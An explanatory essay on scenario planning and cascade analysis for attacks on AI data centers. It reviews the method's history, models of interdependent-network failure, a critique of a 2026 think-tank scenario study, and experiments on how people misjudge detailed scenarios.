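# Scenario planning for attacks on AI infrastructure: how cascade analysis works and where it fails

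## What scenario planning and cascade analysis are

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions under uncertainty. Planners describe plausible courses of events, work out how each would affect them, and check their plans against the results. Cascade analysis, which comes from the study of infrastructure, traces how the failure of one system, such as a power station, causes failures in systems that depend on it. Governments, insurers and researchers combine the two methods to study what would happen if an adversary disabled the data centers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud services.

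A scenario describes a course of events, not necessarily the most likely one, that people use to test their plans. For example, planners might ask what they would do if the power were off for three days. A forecast gives the probability of an event or the future size of some quantity, such as a 2 percent chance of a three-day outage this year, and anyone can later check it against what happened. People easily confuse the two, partly because a detailed story feels more probable than a vague one.

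### From nuclear war to the oil market

Scenario planning took shape in the American military after the Second World War. Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* credits Herman Kahn with refining it. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US armed forces. He joined RAND in 1947 and founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes the work that made him notorious, in which he imagined nuclear wars, estimated the casualties, and described how the survivors would live and rebuild.

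No one had fought such a war, so Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, recommended scenarios partly as artificial case histories to make up for the lack of real ones. He also valued them because they force analysts to deal with details that are easy to skip in an abstract discussion. He conceded that a scenario may not help with the possibilities it leaves out. Critics called scenarios misleading because they could be divorced from reality. Kahn replied that a scenario is not a predictive device, and that critics should fault the particular scenario rather than the method. His reply is fair, but it gives readers no way to tell how much weight a given scenario deserves.

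The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought scenario planning into business. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives an insider's history of that work. Pierre Wack ran the planning group's business environment division from 1971 to 1981 and built the system with his colleague Edward Newland. Shell's older planning system covered the next six years and assumed a world of steady growth. Wack argued that forecasts are usually right, which makes people trust them, but that they fail at the turning points where they matter most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for American growth in 1982 was 2.1 percent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent.

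Shell's first scenarios were failures too. Planners at the French subsidiary combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, and produced four scenarios that managers could not act on. Wack's group then began to look for what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet played out. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which people can predict that the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. The same reasoning, applied to oil producers' reserves and their need for revenue, pointed to a supply crisis. The group also described the comfortable alternative, in which supply kept pace with demand, and showed that it required three "miracles" at once. One was a run of discoveries in every oil province, although Shell's staff gave each province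 only a 30 percent chance.

Shell had prepared for the disruption, but its 1972 scenarios placed it in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers had acted on the warning. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Shell's scenarios as never really having been about prediction, and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) states that they are not "projections, predictions, or preferences". In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sort scenario methods into three main schools and complain of confusion over definitions.

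### The steps of a cascade analysis

A cascade analysis starts from an initiating event, which the analyst can invent or derive from records. For *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, Kane, Webber and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, then wrote a fictional three-phase campaign against the United States and followed it through seven sectors. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, used about 1.4 million county-level power outage records from 2015 to 2023 to identify regions with severe outages year after year. They fed those regions into a simulation of linked power and communication networks. Three regional scenarios accounted for 54.4 percent of the simulated impact, weighted by how persistent each region's outages were. This approach works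 for weather because storms return to the same places, but it is harder to apply to deliberate attacks, which are rarer and happen where the attacker chooses.

The next step is to map dependencies, the links by which one system needs another's output to work. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, describe how Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, mapped them in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Its staff spent five months interviewing officials, manufacturers and utility operators. They then built tables in which each row linked one user to one asset it relied on, such as a substation or a cell tower, with a rating of how critical the link was. Lewis and Petit estimate that assessing direct dependencies takes a few weeks where the collaboration already exists, and that an assessment that follows indirect effects takes months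 to years. The map should also include backup equipment. Argonne's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* (2016) used 3,174 facility surveys to find out who had backup power.

The analyst then uses the map to trace the failure outward in rounds. A first-order effect hits a direct user of the failed system, while a second-order effect hits someone who does not use that system directly but relies on one of its users. *Controlling Cascading Failure* notes that the intermediate system may be in working order but lack what it needs. Indirect links can be larger than direct ones. In an economic model of the United States, *Managing Critical Infrastructure Interdependence through Economic Input-Output Methods* found that upstream interdependencies between transportation and power generation were up to ten times the direct ones.

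Duration often decides the result. In the final phase of the scenario by Kane and colleagues, half of the Washington area loses power for 72 hours, while many backup systems are designed for 48 hours at most. A 40-hour outage would be much milder. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) models the harm from each broken link as growing along a slow, linear or rapid curve. On the paper's scales, a link whose impact peaks at 9 out of 9 after two weeks has an impact after twelve hours of 3 on the slow curve, 4.5 on the linear one and 6 on the rapid one. An analyst who confuses the slow and rapid curves would therefore be off by a factor of two at that point.

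The analyst then adds up the consequences in money, lives or lost hours of service, allowing for substitution (users switching to backups, other suppliers or manual work). Insurers have formulas for estimating the financial losses. The last step is to decide what to duplicate, what to stockpile and whose service to restore first.

A long chain of effects is less certain than any of its links. In the method of Stergiopoulos and colleagues, the risk at the end of a chain is the product of the likelihoods of all its links, multiplied by the impact of the last one. If each of four links has an 80 percent chance of passing the failure on, the failure has a 41 percent chance of reaching the end. When the likelihoods are unknown, the method allows the analyst to set each of them to 1. This makes the failure certain to travel the whole chain, so adding links can only increase the total risk. Someone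 writing a narrative scenario also treats each step as certain, usually without saying so.

### Kinds of dependency and kinds of failure

Most of this work uses vocabulary from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), which distinguishes four kinds of dependency.

- **Physical:** one system needs goods or resources from another, as a water pump needs electricity.
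- **Cyber:** one system needs information from another, as a grid operator needs readings from substations.
- **Geographic:** two systems stand close together, so that one local event can damage both, even if neither uses anything the other makes.
- **Logical:** one system affects another by some route that is neither physical, cyber nor geographic. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, trace this kind to human decisions and add that analysts rarely include it.

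The logical kind can matter a great deal. In 2021, ransomware led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast, and drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Kane and colleagues attribute the local shortages to this panic buying.

Rinaldi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of failure. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one infrastructure disables part of another. In an escalating failure, a disruption makes an independent one worse, for instance when a telephone outage slows crews repairing storm damage. In a common-cause failure, one event hits several systems at the same time.

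A 2004 incident in Rome, which Stergiopoulos and colleagues use as their example, involved both a common-cause failure and a cascade. A broken pipe flooded a telecommunications building. The water knocked out the main power supply and kept the backup generators from starting, which is a common-cause failure inside one building. The loss of the building then cascaded to other services. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in and ticketing, banks and post offices ran late, and the local power company lost remote monitoring and control of its grid. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Putting the main supply and its backup farther apart would have helped with the flood, but not with the airport's reliance on a single telecommunications route.

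### What an AI data center needs, and what needs it

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators. The chips need a steady supply of electricity, with batteries and generators to cover gaps. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the chips also need cooling. Fast internal networks let thousands of chips work on one task, and fiber lines connect the site to its users. Operators also need access to replacement chips, because after a fire they have to buy, ship and install new ones, whereas after a software fault they can restart the machines they have.

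Such buildings handle two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training produces a model and can occupy a large cluster for weeks or months. Engineers save the state of a training run at intervals, so if it is interrupted, they lose the work since the last save and the time it takes to find other chips. Outsiders may notice only that a product comes out later. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests. If it stops, users notice within seconds, and any software that calls the model automatically is affected just as quickly. An operator can move inference to another site if that site has a copy of the model and spare chips.

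Data centers that run AI often also house ordinary cloud services, such as databases, file storage, login systems and rented computers. A bank that uses no AI may have its payment records stored a few rows from an AI cluster. Most of the economic damage in a scenario about an attack on AI infrastructure can therefore come from services unrelated to AI, so an analyst has to say which kind of service has failed. Sometimes AI and other services compete for the same machine. *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (İrsoy and Yağan, 2026) gives the example of a server that handles AI inference and data services in parallel, where heavy demand for one slows the other.

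Cloud companies plan for the loss of buildings. They group data centers into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers and built to fail separately from the others, and they group zones into regions, each covering one geographic area. A customer who runs copies in two zones should survive the loss of one, but surviving the loss of a whole region requires a copy outside it. The remaining zones also need enough capacity to carry the load. Under N-1 planning, a system has enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single site or component. With three equal zones, that means running each at no more than two thirds of its capacity. Keeping that much capacity spare is expensive with AI chips, which are costly and in high demand.

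### A small example

Suppose that a cloud region goes down for two days and that three organizations use it. The figures in the table are invented.

| Organization | Depends on | Fallback | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Region, for its databases | Copy in another region, ready after four hours at half capacity | Stops, then handles half its payments | No further change |
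| Delivery firm | Region, for an AI route planner; payment service, for fuel and customer payments | Old routes and paper lists | Delivers 60 percent of its parcels | Falls to 40 percent, because drivers cannot always pay for fuel |
| Hospital | Region, for patient records and AI note-taking; delivery firm, for supplies | Local copy of records; two days of stock | Works more slowly, postpones routine appointments | Receives 40 percent of its usual supplies |

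Round one is a common-cause failure because all three organizations lose the same region at the same moment. Round two is a cascade. The hospital's supplies depend on the cloud provider indirectly, through the delivery firm and the payment service that firm relies on, so the hospital's managers could not have learned this from their contracts with the provider.

If the hospital keeps using supplies at the normal rate but receives only 40 percent of that amount, its stock shrinks by 0.6 of a day's use each day, so a two-day stock lasts three days and eight hours. When the region comes back after two days, the hospital still has most of a day's stock left. If the outage had lasted five days, the hospital would have run out on the fourth. If the delivery firm decides to carry medical parcels first, there may be no shortage in either case. The outcome depends more on the length of the outage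 and one dispatcher's decision than on anything else in the table.

### Abrupt collapse in coupled networks

The cascade in the example stops after two rounds, but a well-known theoretical result describes networks in which cascades continue past that point. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) models two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in A depends on exactly one node in B, and vice versa. A node works only as long as its partner works and it stays connected to the main cluster of its own network.

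The cascade begins when a random share of the nodes in A fails. Their partners in B fail with them. These losses break B into pieces, and the nodes outside its main cluster stop working. Their partners in A then fail, which breaks A up further. The process repeats until a round brings no new failures.

For networks with randomly placed links, the outcome comes down to a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the share of nodes still working at the end. A single network on its own obeys

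S = p(1 − e^(−kS)),

where the bracket is the chance that a node still has a link to the working cluster. In the coupled system a node needs such a link in both networks, so the bracket is squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The square makes the coupled system collapse abruptly. In a single network, S shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. The coupled system has no small positive solution, so S falls to about 1.26/k as p reaches about 2.46/k, then drops straight to zero. With four links per node, if 35 percent of the nodes fail, 46 percent of the coupled system still works, compared with 59 percent of a single network. If 39 percent fail, the single network still has 54 percent of its nodes, and the coupled system has none.

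Networks with a few highly connected hubs usually withstand random failures well. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, once coupled, these networks become more fragile than uniform ones, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

Real infrastructure departs from these assumptions in several ways, most of which make it less fragile than the model suggests. Few real nodes depend totally on one partner, because they have batteries, stocks or a second supplier. Later work, including *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), treats networks in which only some nodes depend on the other side. With weak enough coupling, the collapse becomes gradual again, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes it for isolated networks. In the model by İrsoy and Yağan, a node that loses one function can keep another, and the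 system can withstand larger failures than one in which every node works fully or not at all. Coupling can even help, as *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* argues, because a communication network that makes a power grid vulnerable also lets its operators see a fault and contain it. The equations also leave out time and repairs. However, the assumption that initial failures are random understates the danger, because an attacker would choose targets deliberately.

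Evidence from more realistic settings mostly shows short cascades. *Cascading Failure Propagation and Perfect Storms in Interdependent Infrastructures* reports 120,000 simulations of power and water networks modeled on the city of Phoenix. In 89 percent of them, the initial transmission line outages did not spread. Other studies use actual incidents. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) draws on a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions reported in the news. *The state and the threat of cascading failure across critical infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), which also uses news reports, found that cascades are fairly common but that most stop quickly, and that they start mainly in energy and telecommunications. Stergiopoulos and colleagues, summarizing such statistics, add that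 a failure rarely reaches systems four or five links away.

News reports over-represent failures that journalists can see, and the data of Luiijf and colleagues end in June 2009, before AI services had many users. Still, the pattern suggests that a scenario about data centers should look first at direct users. Energy and telecommunications cause so many cascades because so many sectors use them directly, and many sectors now use cloud regions directly too. The number of direct users and how long each can manage without the service probably matter more than effects five steps down the chain.

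## A narrative study of attacks on AI data centers, April 2026

A cascade analysis can be purely narrative. The analyst invents an attack, describes what fails after it, and draws policy conclusions without estimating how likely or how large any of it would be. *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers* (Al Neyadi, 2026) takes this approach. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, published the study on 23 April 2026. TRENDS's *AI Enhances Regional Crisis Prediction* describes Al Neyadi as an Emirati academic who specializes in AI.

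Al Neyadi examines why AI data centers have become valuable targets for cyberattacks and who is responsible for protecting them. Al Neyadi mainly argues that governments should classify the data centers as critical infrastructure, the legal category for systems whose failure would seriously harm a country.

### Four stages and three scenarios

Al Neyadi lists four stages of analysis: a review of research on infrastructure protection and systemic risk, a comparison of British, European and American rules, a classification of cyber threats to AI, and a set of attack scenarios. The study doesn't include the comparison of rules. This is a serious omission because the study's main recommendation is a change in regulation, and readers cannot tell which jurisdictions have already made it. Britain, for example, designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024.

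The classification has four types of threat: model theft or tampering, data poisoning, disruption through a building's physical systems, and supply chain compromise. The study includes scenarios for the first three, but supply chain compromise appears only as one step in the model theft scenario.

In the theft scenario, a skilled hacking group spends several weeks copying an advanced model that is used both commercially and for national security. The thieves use it to speed up AI development in their own country and to build tools for further attacks. In the poisoning scenario, a criminal organization corrupts the training data for banks' fraud detection models until the models classify some money laundering as normal. The usual performance measures still look acceptable, so no one notices until a major incident leads to an investigation. The operator then has to rebuild the data and retrain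 the models.

The data center keeps running in both of these stories. In the poisoning case, wrong answers spread, and the harm depends on how long they go unnoticed rather than on how fast engineers can restore a service. Only the disruption scenario describes an outage, so it is the one to compare with other cascade analyses.

### The disruption scenario, link by link

**The initiating event.** In the scenario, finance, health care and logistics in several countries depend on one regional AI data center, and a state-sponsored group uses a cyberattack to interfere with its cooling. The scenario cites no source for this. Earlier in the study, Al Neyadi claims that attackers are probing industrial control systems and cites a 2021 paper by Makrakis and colleagues, which, judging by its title, analyzes real incidents at industrial sites. That kind of source is suitable for the attack. The bolder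 assumption is that three sectors in several countries rely on a single center, and Al Neyadi gives no example of one. The study supports the related claim that AI work is concentrated in a few regions by citing a survey of edge computing, which means processing data close to where people and devices produce it.

In the scenario, automatic safeguards slow the chips as they heat up and then switch them off. This is plausible, given how much heat the chips produce, but the citation is much weaker support. Al Neyadi claims that trouble with power or building systems hits AI operations at once, and cites a paper by Parker and Grote whose title is about the design of jobs in a digital world. The scenario also doesn't mention that the safeguards are there to save the hardware. If they work, the operator can restart the machines once the cooling is back, so the safeguards that start the outage may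 also shorten it.

**Payments, logistics and hospitals.** Fraud detection slows down, electronic payment gateways stop working, logistics systems no longer update their routes, and some hospitals lose AI tools for triage (deciding which patients to treat first). The only source cited for all of this is a 2025 paper by Ande and colleagues on AI fraud detection in American supply chains. Judging by its title, the paper could show that companies use AI to detect fraud, but it is unlikely to show what happens to payments or hospitals when the AI stops.

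The scenario does not explain why the payment gateways fail. They may run in the same building, or they may be waiting for a result from the fraud model. In the second case, a payment company could switch to fixed rules, such as a limit on the size of each transaction, and accept some extra fraud. All the users in this step depend directly on the center, so these are first-order effects, and almost none of them spread further.

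**Partial recovery.** Operators move work to data centers elsewhere. Those centers have too little capacity and respond more slowly because they are farther away, so the operators drop less important work to protect critical services. This link has no source, although the size of the disaster depends on it. Suppose a provider has five equal centers and loses one. If each was running at 80 percent of capacity, the other four can carry everything. At 90 percent, the provider must drop 11 percent of its work. If at least that much of the work can wait, the payment gateways and triage tools come back as soon as the transfer is complete. Al Neyadi does not say whether the transfer takes minutes or weeks.

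**The regulatory response.** In the study's scenario, markets fluctuate, the public worries, the provider's reputation suffers, and the authorities designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure. The source cited here is a 2025 work by Adegbenjo on the security capabilities and risks of large language models. Its subtitle mentions critical infrastructure and governance, so it may be relevant to the policy, but it is an odd source for a prediction about how governments react to an outage.

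The study's broader claims have similar problems. Al Neyadi cites *Edge Intelligence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2019) for the statement that a breach at one critical facility could set off cascades across industries and borders. *Edge Intelligence* surveys ways to move AI processing from distant data centers to nearby servers and devices, mainly to reduce delay, cost and privacy risks. If anything, it describes a form of substitution, because a hospital that runs its triage tool on a local server can keep using it when a distant center fails.

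Al Neyadi compares the failure of a major AI center to the loss of a global payment network, and cites Ginzburg-Ganz, Lifshits and colleagues (2025), *Technical Challenges of AI Data Center Integration into Power Grids*. The survey describes a different cascade risk, in which data centers' protective equipment disconnects them from the grid after a slight disturbance. In one incident, 60 data centers in the territory of Dominion Energy, an American utility, disconnected together, and the grid lost 1.5 gigawatts of demand. Such a sudden loss can cause nearby generators to lose synchronization with the grid. A shutdown at a large AI center could therefore affect the electricity supply around it, a possibility the disruption scenario leaves out.

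Other citations have no visible connection to the text. *General Practitioners' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems* (Buck, Doctor and colleagues, 2022), cited for the claim that research on the security of AI infrastructure is lacking, reports interviews with 18 German family doctors about AI in diagnosis. *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* (Pham, 2025), cited in support of adding AI data centers to official definitions of critical infrastructure, reviews medical ethics and law. These problems don't make the scenario false, but the 60 references add little to its credibility, and most of the links in the scenario are best treated as the author's own judgment.

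### What a narrative cascade leaves out

The table lists what the disruption scenario lacks. It can serve as a checklist for other studies of this kind.

| Element | What the scenario contains | What an analyst would add |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | None, for the attack or for any link | Base rates of comparable attacks, or a range with reasons |
| Duration | None | Time to restart, to repair and to replace equipment |
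| Magnitude | "Certain hospitals", with no counts of users, payments or money | Number of users and loss per hour |
| Dependency map | Names of sectors | Which organization relies on which service, and how heavily |
| Substitution | Backup centers that are short of capacity | Manual work, simpler software and other suppliers |
| Alternative branches | One course of events | A quick repair; a failure at several sites; an attack that does not work |

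Al Neyadi states that the study uses no quantitative models, so the absence of numbers is a choice. The study could still have covered substitution and alternative branches, which need no numbers. For example, a qualitative paragraph on what a hospital does in its first hour without the triage tool would have shown whether patients come to harm or only wait longer.

### The strikes that the study does not mention

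On 1 March 2026, a little over seven weeks before the study appeared, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Emirates. Al Neyadi's study does not mention the strikes. It recommends physical security among other protective measures, but the attacks in all three scenarios are cyberattacks.

The study may have been finished well before it was published. None of its references is dated 2026, and the latest appears to be the survey by Ginzburg-Ganz and colleagues, which came out on 26 December 2025. Al Neyadi was therefore still working on the text after that day, and a draft finished in January or February would explain why the study doesn't mention the strikes. The references are not conclusive, since an author writing in April could also rely on the previous year's reading. Another TRENDS Research & Advisory publication, *Has Iran Exposed Everything?*, does discuss the strikes and calls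 for defenses that combine cybersecurity with the protection of buildings. Even if the draft was finished before the strikes, there were seven weeks before publication in which someone could have added a paragraph about them.

The strikes matter for two links in the scenario. An operator may be able to restart the same machines after a protective shutdown, but a drone can destroy them along with the cooling and power equipment. The scenario also relies on other data centers for recovery, which works only if the attacker has not attacked them too. Kahn's caveat about omitted possibilities applies here, because the scenario omits one that had already happened.

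### Two works of June 2026

Two publications from June 2026 deal with the same subject and fill different gaps.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a qualitative model of how countries compete for control over AI. Clancy works at a University of Maryland security laboratory and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. They use causal loop diagrams, in which arrows connect quantities that affect one another and can form loops. In one loop, more use of AI creates a shortage of electricity, which prompts investment. The new supply allows further growth, which leads to the next shortage. If the investment comes too late, the shortage suppresses demand.

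The model contains the same kind of circle for AI chips, electricity, water, skilled workers and data. These inputs take different amounts of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may still stall for lack of power or water to run them. Clancy and Naugle then add an adversary that chooses which inputs to degrade, and the first country can do the same in return.

The study provides much of the supply-side detail that Al Neyadi's scenario lacks. It maps what a data center depends on, includes delays explicitly, and allows some substitution, since a country that reaches its own limits can use foreign models, infrastructure and workers. The adversary's choice also creates alternative branches, although Clancy and Naugle do not follow each one to its end. They leave out hospitals, banks and all other users of AI services, give no probability of attack, and leave a numerical simulation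 for future work. They began in January 2026 and discuss the March strikes, so at least one project already under way took the strikes into account.

A supplement gives values for many of the model's quantities, which lets readers find large errors that would be hard to notice in a purely verbal scenario. For example, it multiplies published estimates of 30 to 100 kilowatts of power per rack by four because one cabinet holds four AI servers. But in the data center industry, "rack" normally means the whole cabinet, so the result is probably about four times too high.

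*Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, relies more on actual incidents than on invented ones. It covers the March strikes, intrusions into American utilities, and cases in which data centers unexpectedly disconnected from the grid. The intrusions include a 2023 attack that forced a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to switch to manual operation, the kind of fallback that Al Neyadi's scenario leaves out. In another, hackers linked to China spent ten months inside the systems of a small Massachusetts utility. Such cases are evidence that attackers can gain access, but a count of intrusions would be a poor base rate for outages, because many intruders never cause one.

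According to the report, a medium-sized cooling system uses about 110 million gallons of water a year, and large facilities use up to 5 million gallons a day. Many of them get this water from small local utilities with few IT staff. On substitution, the American Security Project explains that a fully fault-tolerant data center needs a duplicate of everything, including the AI hardware, and that demand for AI computing exceeds supply.

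The study puts data center availability at 1 percent, citing the property firm JLL. The figure probably refers to space that is free to rent. An empty hall contains no chips, and a fully rented one may contain idle machines, so the figure is a poor measure of how much computing is in reserve. If it did mean that every center ran at 99 percent of capacity, the provider with five centers in the earlier example would have to drop 19 percent of its work after losing one.

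The American Security Project estimates that protection would require at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing and $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030. It does not estimate what an outage would cost, how long one would last or how likely an attack is. Its closest figures are ratings from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, which scored insider threats to the power system at 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact. According to the report, AI data centers have no equivalent rating.

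It also makes part of the legal comparison that Al Neyadi promised. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States and makes a federal agency responsible for each. Data centers are not a separate sector, so no agency takes the lead when someone attacks one. The American Security Project recommends making AI data centers the seventeenth sector and requiring that their dependencies on water and power be mapped. This argument is easier to check than a scenario because the list is public.

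### What a story can do without probabilities

The best argument for narrative scenarios is that much of their value does not depend on how likely the attack is. A hospital manager who reads Al Neyadi's scenario can ask whether the staff could sort patients without the triage tool. A payment company can check whether its gateway stops working when its fraud model fails. Both questions are worth asking whether the chance of an attack is 1 percent or 20 percent, and the answers are also useful in ordinary outages. Any estimate of that chance would be hard to justify, because the attack depends on the decisions of an adversary who may react to the defenses.

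The same defense applies to classification, because a government deciding whether a facility is critical mainly needs to know how bad losing it would be. None of the three criteria Al Neyadi lists (strategic importance, irreplaceability and the potential for cascading effects) is a probability.

This is a good answer to the complaint about missing probabilities, but it does not excuse the other gaps. The study calls a data center irreplaceable, yet in its own scenario the operators move at least the critical work elsewhere. It also claims a potential for cascades without mapping the dependencies that would cause them. A scenario can give officials a reason to investigate substitution and dependencies, but they would still need to do that investigation.

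For planning, the story would also have to be more specific. It has no particular hospital, no time of day and no account of what anyone does while the service is down. Kahn valued this kind of detail, but each added detail makes the exact course of events less probable even as it makes the story more convincing.

### Whether the recommendations follow

Several of Al Neyadi's proposals do address the scenarios. The study combines its protective measures in a framework called the AI Infrastructure Cyber Shield, which includes secure power and cooling controls against the disruption, tighter limits on access to models against the theft, and records of where data came from against the poisoning. Cooperation between countries on incident response makes sense for a data center that serves several of them. The proposal that governments require interdependency mapping is perhaps the most useful,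 because the disruption scenario depends on links that no one in the study has measured.

The case for classifying AI data centers as critical infrastructure is weaker. The authorities in the scenario do this after the attack, and the study then recommends that governments do the same. Al Neyadi wrote that ending, so it is not independent evidence for the policy. The study also has no second version of the scenario, with the classification already in force before the attack, to show what the policy would prevent.

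The scenario's recovery stage points to different measures. Services stay down because the backup centers lack room and the users seem to have no other way to work. Al Neyadi recommends unspecified "operational resilience measures", but no minimum for spare capacity and no requirement that hospitals or payment companies keep a fallback. The American Security Project, which treats the shortage of capacity as a central problem, does recommend building more data centers for redundancy and speeding up permits for the power plants to run them.

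## Experiments on how people judge scenarios and rare events

A detailed story can lead people to judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Researchers have measured this effect in professional forecasters and have also tested whether people notice what a list of possible failures leaves out.

### Detailed stories and their outcomes

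In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 people who attended a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, since relations might also break down for some other reason. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the combination and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

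The gap was smaller for a question about oil. Forecasters gave a 0.22 percent chance to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people who hear of such a fall already think of high prices. They also tested 245 students in British Columbia, who put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent. The estimate rose to 3.1 percent when the question named a Californian earthquake as the cause.

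Each of these people saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who reads a published scenario also has no shorter version to compare it with.

Tversky and Kahneman trace the error to the link between cause and effect. People naturally ask how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland. The answer is fairly high, which raises their estimate of the chance that both would happen. Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58 percent chose the combination. When the question gave the age of an unrelated man instead, only 29 percent made the error.

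Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students who ranked the possible findings of a police investigation rated "killed one of his employees" as less likely than the same killing done to keep the employee from talking to the police. Attack scenarios usually give the attacker a motive. The thieves in Al Neyadi's scenario, for example, want to speed up their own country's AI development.

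Tversky and Kahneman found that professional forecasters can overrate a detailed story by a factor of three without noticing. They chose questions that they expected to produce errors, so their results don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary work.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with general causes branching into specific ones. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when large branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats the main figures.

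Researchers showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a category for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch and to "other". A second group saw a tree with three of the branches removed. Since the missing causes still make cars fail, these students should have added the missing share to "other". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

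| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the gap | "Other" in their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

When the same three branches were missing, the students moved 16 percent of the missing share into "other" and the mechanics moved 41 percent, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so the exact size of their advantage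 is uncertain.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. This matters more for planning than the shares do, because an incomplete list can make the total risk seem smaller. People also gave a branch more importance when the researchers presented it as two separate branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability), they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Trust could be a particular problem with expert reports. A reader who sees three scenarios from a research institute may reasonably assume that the institute considered other possibilities and found them minor. All three of Al Neyadi's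 scenarios are cyberattacks, so a reader who assumed this would have ruled out drones.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts over many years and scored them against what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he also describes an attempt to improve the forecasts with scenarios. Experts imagined a range of futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy.

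According to Econlib's summary (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. The experts had raised their estimates for events that did not occur, so the exercise made them less accurate. Tetlock argues that each specific path (Quebec leaves, then Alberta flirts with the United States) is vivid and plausible, which makes it hard for people to keep the remaining possibilities in mind.

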